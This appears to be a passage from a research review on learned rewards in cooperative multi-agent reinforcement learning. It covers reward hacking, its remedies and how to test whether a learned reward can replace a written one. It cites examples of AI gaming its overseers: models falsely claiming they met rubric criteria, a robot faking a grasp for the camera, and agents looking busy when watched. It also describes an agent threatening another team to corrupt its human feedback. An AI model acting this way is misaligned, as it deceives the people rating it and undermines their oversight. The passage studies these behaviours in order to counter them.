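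This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental finding. Carroll and colleagues showed that agents adapt to particular training partners, but their agents learned from a written reward rather than a learned one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward hacking can spread from one coding agent to its teammates, at rates that vary widely between models, but the reward was also written, in the form of a test.

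### Pleasing the rater

An assistant trained on a person's judgements may learn to look helpful instead of being helpful. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The reward model's biases include a preference for long answers, flattery and answers that claim to be correct. The policy can learn to exploit a bias because it rewards the same features every time, whereas noise favours different answers each time and tends to average out over training.

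Experiments have confirmed this distortion in single language models trained with automated judges. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria when the requested explanation or derivation was missing, and the judge could still give those answers high scores. By step 600, all eight answers to the same prompt received full credit in 41.2% of cases. In those cases, the training algorithm could not use the judge's scores to distinguish a real solution from a confident claim.

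Agents can also fool the people who rate them. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to succeed. In cooperative tasks, the rater may be the person the agent is helping, and may see only part of what it does. A cooking agent could learn to look busy whenever its partner is watching. The evidence from language models makes this plausible for teams, but those models worked alone.

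### Influencing what other agents learn

If agents learn their goals from people, one agent may gain by changing what another agent learns. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) illustrates this with two teams, each made up of a person and an AI agent. Each agent chooses between 90 vaccines of one type and 50 of each of two types, the same choice the robot faces with paperclips and staples in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game. Each agent has to infer its person's preferences from what people say they want.

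If one agent threatens to destroy all the vaccines, the person on the other team does best by giving in and not revealing their true preference, so that team's agent learns the wrong reward. The threatening agent can influence the reward model through this human feedback, without needing to alter the model directly.

Ward and colleagues suggest designing agents to assume that people have similar preferences. One person's honest choice then helps every agent learn about its own goal, so agents have a reason to observe that choice instead of interfering with it. Suppose the two people prefer different types, but the weights they give to the first type differ by less than 1/18. Both weights must then lie between 4/9 and 5/9. At 5/9, making 90 of the preferred type is worth 90 × 5/9 = 50, the same as making 50 of each, and between those limits 50 of each is better. An agent that observes both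 honest choices can therefore work out that it should make 50 of each.

The remedy can fail if people want different things. It also weakens as the agent becomes certain of its own goal and has less to learn from other people. Ward and colleagues add that an agent might start interrogating people for information. They show with one worked example that the incentive can exist, but they ran no experiment to test whether trained agents would act on it.

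The example involves separate teams with their own goals. Agents that share a learned team reward have less reason to mislead each other about it, but they could all gain by misleading whoever supplies the labels.

### Fresh labels

Collecting labels during training directly counteracts distribution shift. In the first kitchen example, once the cooks only pretend to be busy, every new clip shows them doing so. But labellers must compare the new clips with older ones of cooks sharing the work, because comparing the new clips only with each other can't show that they are all worse than the older ones.

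Gao and colleagues derive the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If researchers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and fit a new reward model each time, the final oracle score increases by

βd log k.

Four rounds add about 1.39βd, and sixteen add twice that, so each further gain takes many more rounds. The calculation, which Gao and colleagues didn't test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed.

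The best evidence for teams comes from Liu and colleagues, whose agents did better with labels collected in rounds than with the same number collected before training. But refitting the reward model can destabilise training, as it may have done when their agents used a critic. McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah results suggest that fresh labels can also leave the reward model unable to guide a beginner if they come mostly from skilled agents. Keeping some early labels should help, but their experiments didn't test this.

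New labels also don't help when the rater makes the same mistake every time. A rater who mistakes busyness for helpfulness will keep favouring busy agents.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several reward models, most simply by averaging their scores. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes. If one of five models scores the show of busyness at 9 and the others score it at 1, the average is 2.6, well below the 8.1 for sharing the work. But if all five learned from people who had been fooled, the average is still 9, and the show of busyness scores higher than sharing the work.

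Ensembles had a clear but small success in McKinney and colleagues' grid world. Their results in language models are more modest. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

Yang and colleagues tried a method related to ensembling that takes less compute. At each training step, they randomly left out 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score for their largest model fell 16.4 points from its peak when they left out half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points when they used them all. For the smallest model, leaving out half the criteria brought no late improvement on the medical benchmark.

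### Penalties for straying from a reference policy

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when agents depart from a reference policy. Language-model developers usually base the penalty on the KL divergence between the two policies. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the oracle's score as stopping training early. It didn't produce a better model at the same distance from the original, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

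Laidlaw and colleagues use their theorem to design a different penalty:

learned return − λ√χ², with λ = σ_learned × √(1 − r²).

In the kitchen example, λ is about 0.3. Sharing the work scores 8.1 − 0.3 = 7.8, while the show of busyness scores 9 − 9.3 = −0.3. The policy with the highest penalised score would still make a show of busyness about 0.5% of the time, five times as often as in the data.

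This penalty applies to the situations agents reach as well as the actions they choose, which matters when small changes in their actions add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

The table gives median true returns over five runs, with higher numbers better. The returns for traffic and diabetes are in thousands:

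| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes treatment | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the reference policy. The χ² penalty improved results in all four tasks, although in the pandemic simulation the result remained far from the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward. Only the language model used a learned reward. In that task, the two penalties differ only in their measure of divergence, and their results were close. The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers could identify because they had the true reward. Developers without the true reward would have to choose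 the strength another way.

All such penalties rely on the reference policy being worth staying close to. Liu and colleagues' untrained agents rarely cooperated, so good teamwork was itself unusual. If sharing the work had made up 0.1% of the kitchen data, a χ² penalty would have discouraged it and the show of busyness equally.

Larger teams make this harder. Suppose each of three cooks independently did something 10% of the time and now always does it. χ² is 9 for each cook alone but 999 for their joint behaviour. A penalty on joint behaviour can therefore block useful new teamwork, while separate penalties on each cook can miss a harmful combination that almost never appeared in the data.

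## How to test whether one reward can replace the other

None of the remedies for distortion guarantees that a learned reward is safe to optimise, so anyone who wants to replace an environment reward has to test the agents it produces. A good experiment would train three groups of teams with the same agents, tasks, training algorithm and compute:

- The written-reward group trains on the environment reward.
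- The oracle-label group trains on a reward model fitted to labels that the environment reward generates.
- The human-label group trains on a reward model fitted to the same number of labels from people.

The researchers then score every team by the written reward. They also have people compare recordings of the teams without being told which group each team belongs to. These judges should not be the people who supplied the labels, and they should watch whole episodes. Otherwise, a trick that fooled the labellers in short clips would probably fool the judges too.

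### What each comparison measures

| Groups compared | Difference in written score | Difference in human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward and oracle labels | What training loses by recovering the reward from comparisons | Whether people notice that loss |
| Oracle labels and human labels | How far human labels lead away from the written goal | Whether people prefer the result |
| Written reward and human labels | The total change in score | Whether the substitution serves people as well |

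Suppose teams in a kitchen average returns of 200 when trained on the written reward, 185 with oracle labels and 160 with human labels. The teams lose 15 points because the reward model doesn't fully recover the written reward. They lose another 25 when people supply the labels, either because people make mistakes or because they care about something other than soup. If the judges prefer the human-label teams to the oracle-label teams, the human-label teams probably gave up those 25 points for something people value, such as a partner who keeps out of the way. If the judges prefer the oracle-label teams, the human labels were probably too noisy or too few.

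Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, used a similar design with agents that work alone. Their four tasks were balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, driving a car to a goal and crossing a maze with lava to reach food. They trained agents on the written reward, on about 600 oracle labels, and on labels from 62 people. With oracle labels, agents matched the written reward on the pendulum and car tasks and did slightly worse on the other two. With human labels, agents came close to the oracle-label results on the pendulum and spacecraft tasks but failed on the car and maze tasks.

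All the labelled clips in these tests came from agents trained on the written reward, but nobody would have that reward if the reward model were the only option. Bewley and Lecue also scored the agents only by the written reward. This limitation hardly matters when a car ignores its goal, but in closer cases we can't tell from the score whether people would have preferred the lower-scoring agent. The DeepMind study in Playhouse used human judges but had no oracle-label group.

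### Accuracy on held-out preferences

The easiest test is to withhold some labelled pairs during fitting and count how often the reward model picks the preferred one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a standard test of this kind for language models. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% on those. Across 113 reward models, the test score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models chose from 16 candidates (best-of-n sampling).

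The score was a much weaker predictor of training results. Malik and colleagues trained language models with PPO on 17 of the reward models. Those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the test produced similarly good policies, as long as they suited the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different starting model than the policy, even when it scored high on the test. They reported the best checkpoint from each setup, which would hide any later decline from over-optimisation.

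Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why accuracy matters more for choosing answers than for training. A perfectly accurate model always finds the best of n answers, because only the ranking matters. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a team currently shows three behaviours, and a reward model scores them 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02. It may rank every pair correctly, but it gives the algorithm almost no reason to prefer one behaviour to another. The researchers prove a minimum training time that grows in proportion to

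(variance of the rewards)^(−1/3),

so reducing the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum.

In the main experiment, a language model improved more slowly when trained with a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.111 than with less accurate models with higher variance. One of the more effective reward models had an accuracy of only 66% on the policy's own answers and a variance of 0.630. For the first couple of epochs, training on some learned rewards raised the oracle's score faster than training on the oracle itself. A learned reward can therefore produce better results on the written measure simply because it is easier to learn from. With longer training, the oracle's score levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell.

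Some reward model errors can help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true reward is 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer, training first makes that answer dominant and can then stall for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1 sends the policy straight towards the best answer, even though an accuracy test would count that score as a serious error.

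Shang and colleagues therefore designed a measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores the worse answer below the policy's current average, since training is unlikely to reinforce such an answer. They trained four language models on 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. The experiments used another reward model as the truth, so they don't show how well either measure predicts human judgement.

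A reward model can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. In one example, a person says a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. Training with this reward model could lead to more bullet points without making replies more sympathetic.

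The researchers compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B eventually collapsed. On one benchmark, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Many other differences between the two models could explain the result, but Lai and colleagues also obtained better policies after training reward models to give sound reasons. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them, so "sound" here largely means that Gemini agreed.

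Better benchmarks may narrow the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with policy quality than those of other benchmarks, for both best-of-n sampling and PPO. However, none of these studies tested teams. For a team, the held-out pairs should include clips from the newly trained agents and clips where only one agent changes its behaviour.

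### Distances between reward functions

Researchers who have an oracle reward can compare it with the learned one directly. A useful distance between the two first removes differences that can't affect which policies are best, such as scale and potential-based shaping. Simply subtracting one from the other is misleading, because rewards of 20 and 1 per soup lead to the same behaviour, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 lead to opposite behaviour despite being much closer in value.

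*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters S, S′ and A stand for states and actions drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and E is the average over those draws. If a designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, all the potentials cancel and C stays the same. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it to a distance:

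distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71, and opposite rewards 1. In the 2020 experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in new environments.

The EPIC distance depends on the distribution chosen to compute it. In the kitchen example, the reward model overrates a rare behaviour, looking busy. If each behaviour is treated as a single action, the distance is about 0.09 when the three behaviours are as frequent as in the data and about 0.82 when they are equally frequent. A small distance on the original data therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking.

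*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies another weakness in EPIC. EPIC combines states at random, so its comparison may include impossible moves, such as a cook jumping across the kitchen in one step. The reward model's training data contained no such moves, so its scores for them can distort the distance. The paper's alternative, DARD, accounts for how the environment moves from one state to the next.

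Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove one more irrelevant difference. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. A reward of 20 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 10 every time, so the two rank all policies identically. STARC distances ignore this difference as well as shaping and scale. One version replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

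where V is the return that a fixed policy expects from a state. The result is how much better or worse the action is than following that policy. The method then rescales both results and measures how far apart they are.

A STARC distance d is zero only if both rewards rank all policies the same way. More generally, if the learned reward favours a switch from one policy to another, the loss in true return is at most

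U × (best true return − worst true return) × d,

where U is a constant for the environment and the chosen distance. There is also a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that the learned reward would approve some harmful switch. Training might never make that switch.

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and lost return was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates were less reliable in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movement. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, compared with 1.7 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, so they could help researchers choose between reward models, but a fixed threshold for accepting a reward model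 would have been meaningless.

The theory covers single agents, and Skalse and colleagues leave teams for later work. Treating a team as one agent that chooses joint actions would probably be overcautious, because the distance would include joint policies that agents with partial views can't carry out. Calculating a distance also requires a true reward, so distances suit the oracle-label group. For the human-label group, they only measure how far people's judgements depart from the written rule.

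### The retraining test

The retraining test involves training new agents on a frozen reward, as McKinney and colleagues did, and scoring them by an independent measure. The researchers argue that a reward model that works only for the agent trained alongside it has helped train a policy but has not really captured the goal. The test matters most to a developer who plans to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a larger network.

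If agents trained on the learned reward fail, either the reward or the training algorithm could be at fault, so researchers should also train new agents on the written reward. If both groups fail, the algorithm may be too weak for the task. For teams, it also helps to retrain every member in some runs and only one in others, because a single new agent can rely on teammates who already know what to do.

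Freezing the reward too early can also hurt performance. Bewley and Lecue had one person label clips while an agent learned, then fixed the reward after 100 episodes and continued training. The agent's true performance gradually fell. In the spacecraft task, the learned reward was high near the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. When they spread a similar number of labels over more episodes, the learned reward was high for slow descent, and performance did not decline.

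### Play with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can develop habits that work only with each other. Cross-play tests for this by pairing agents from separate training runs. *OvercookedV2* suits this test because its cooks don't all have the same information. Ten training runs, each producing one pair of cooks, give 90 new pairs, with the left-hand cook from one run and the right-hand cook from another.

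Suppose teams trained on the written reward average 200 with their usual partners and 120 with unfamiliar ones, while teams trained on the reward learned from human labels average 160 and 140. The written reward is better for a fixed team, but the learned reward is better for a helper that will meet new partners.

Pairing agents only within their own group can make a learned reward look better than it is. If all the labelled clips show onions passed over the left-hand counter, the reward model may reward that habit. Every new cook trained on it would then pass to the left and work well with the others, but confuse a person who waits on the right. The test should therefore include partners from the other groups, and people where possible. All the groups also need the same range of starting situations, because Gessler and colleagues found that the starting situations alone can change cross-play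 scores considerably.

### Conduct that the score leaves out

A team score doesn't show who did the work, so researchers can also measure each cook's completed steps, idle time and blocked moves. For an assistant, they can count how often the person has to repeat a request or undo the assistant's work.

Another check is to replace each cook in turn with a partner who stands still. If the team's return falls from 200 to 180 without cook 1 and to 20 without cook 2, cook 2 was doing nearly all the work. The drop can overstate the replaced cook's contribution, because the idle partner can block a corridor, and a cook who has learned to wait for a dish may wait forever.

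An even split of the work isn't always best, because one cook may be nearer the pot or a person may prefer to do the chopping. Researchers should choose the measures before they see the results, check that people care about them, and keep them out of the training reward. If agents are rewarded for looking equally busy, the count is no longer independent evidence that they share useful work.

### Reading a learned reward

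Some faults are visible in the reward itself if it has a readable form. Bewley and Lecue fit rewards as decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the situation, such as whether a car is within a certain distance of its goal, and every path ends in a fixed reward.

The tree for the failed car task showed that the model rewarded reaching the goal, but also penalised leaving a narrow strip of road and, in some positions, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so most successful trips in the labelled clips went straight ahead, and the model learned to penalise leaving the strip, as if staying in it were part of the task. A better balance of starting positions could have prevented this. In a kitchen task, a similar tree might show that a cook earns reward for standing idle near the counter while a partner serves.

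Inspection can reveal faults but can't rule them out, and it gets harder as tasks grow. The maze tree had only nine possible rewards, based on two position measurements, whereas a model that takes in the joint history of two language-model agents has no such short list of inputs. The nearest equivalent is to check the reasons a language-model judge writes down, but those reasons may not be what determined its verdict.

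### How large a loss is acceptable?

On Liu and colleagues' travel task, the written reward led by 5.7 percentage points, with five runs per group. Suppose the standard deviation between runs was 4 points in both groups. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is

5.7 ± 2.306 × 4 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 5.7 ± 5.8,

or about −0.1 to 11.5 points. The multiplier 2.306 comes from the t distribution, which allows for the small number of runs. The interval includes zero, so the data don't establish a loss. They don't establish equivalence either, because a loss of 11 points would also be compatible with them.

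To justify a substitution, researchers should decide before the experiment on the largest loss they would accept, which statisticians call a non-inferiority margin. The learned reward passes if the whole interval for the loss lies below the margin. With a margin of 3 points, an interval from −1 to 2 passes. An interval from 1 to 2.5 also passes, even though the learned reward is clearly worse, because the loss is acceptable. An interval from −0.1 to 11.5 is inconclusive.

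The margin should depend on how much the written reward improves the team. In the travel task, it raised the pass rate by 10 points over the untrained team. A 12-point margin would let the learned reward pass in this example, but it would also accept a team that had learned nothing. A 3-point margin requires the learned reward to keep at least 70% of the improvement.

Testing for a 3-point margin takes many more runs. If the two rewards are truly equal and the standard deviation is 4, an 80% chance of passing requires nearly 30 runs per group. The travel test would also need more trips, because each trip was worth 4.5 points and more runs can't make up for a small set of test tasks.

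Human judgement and conduct each need a separate margin. For judgement, researchers might require that judges prefer the human-label teams to the written-reward teams in at least 45% of comparisons, where 50% means no preference. If the observed share is 50%, about 400 independent comparisons would put the lower end of the confidence interval just above 45%. Repeated judgements of the same few teams aren't independent, so the recordings need to come from many training runs.
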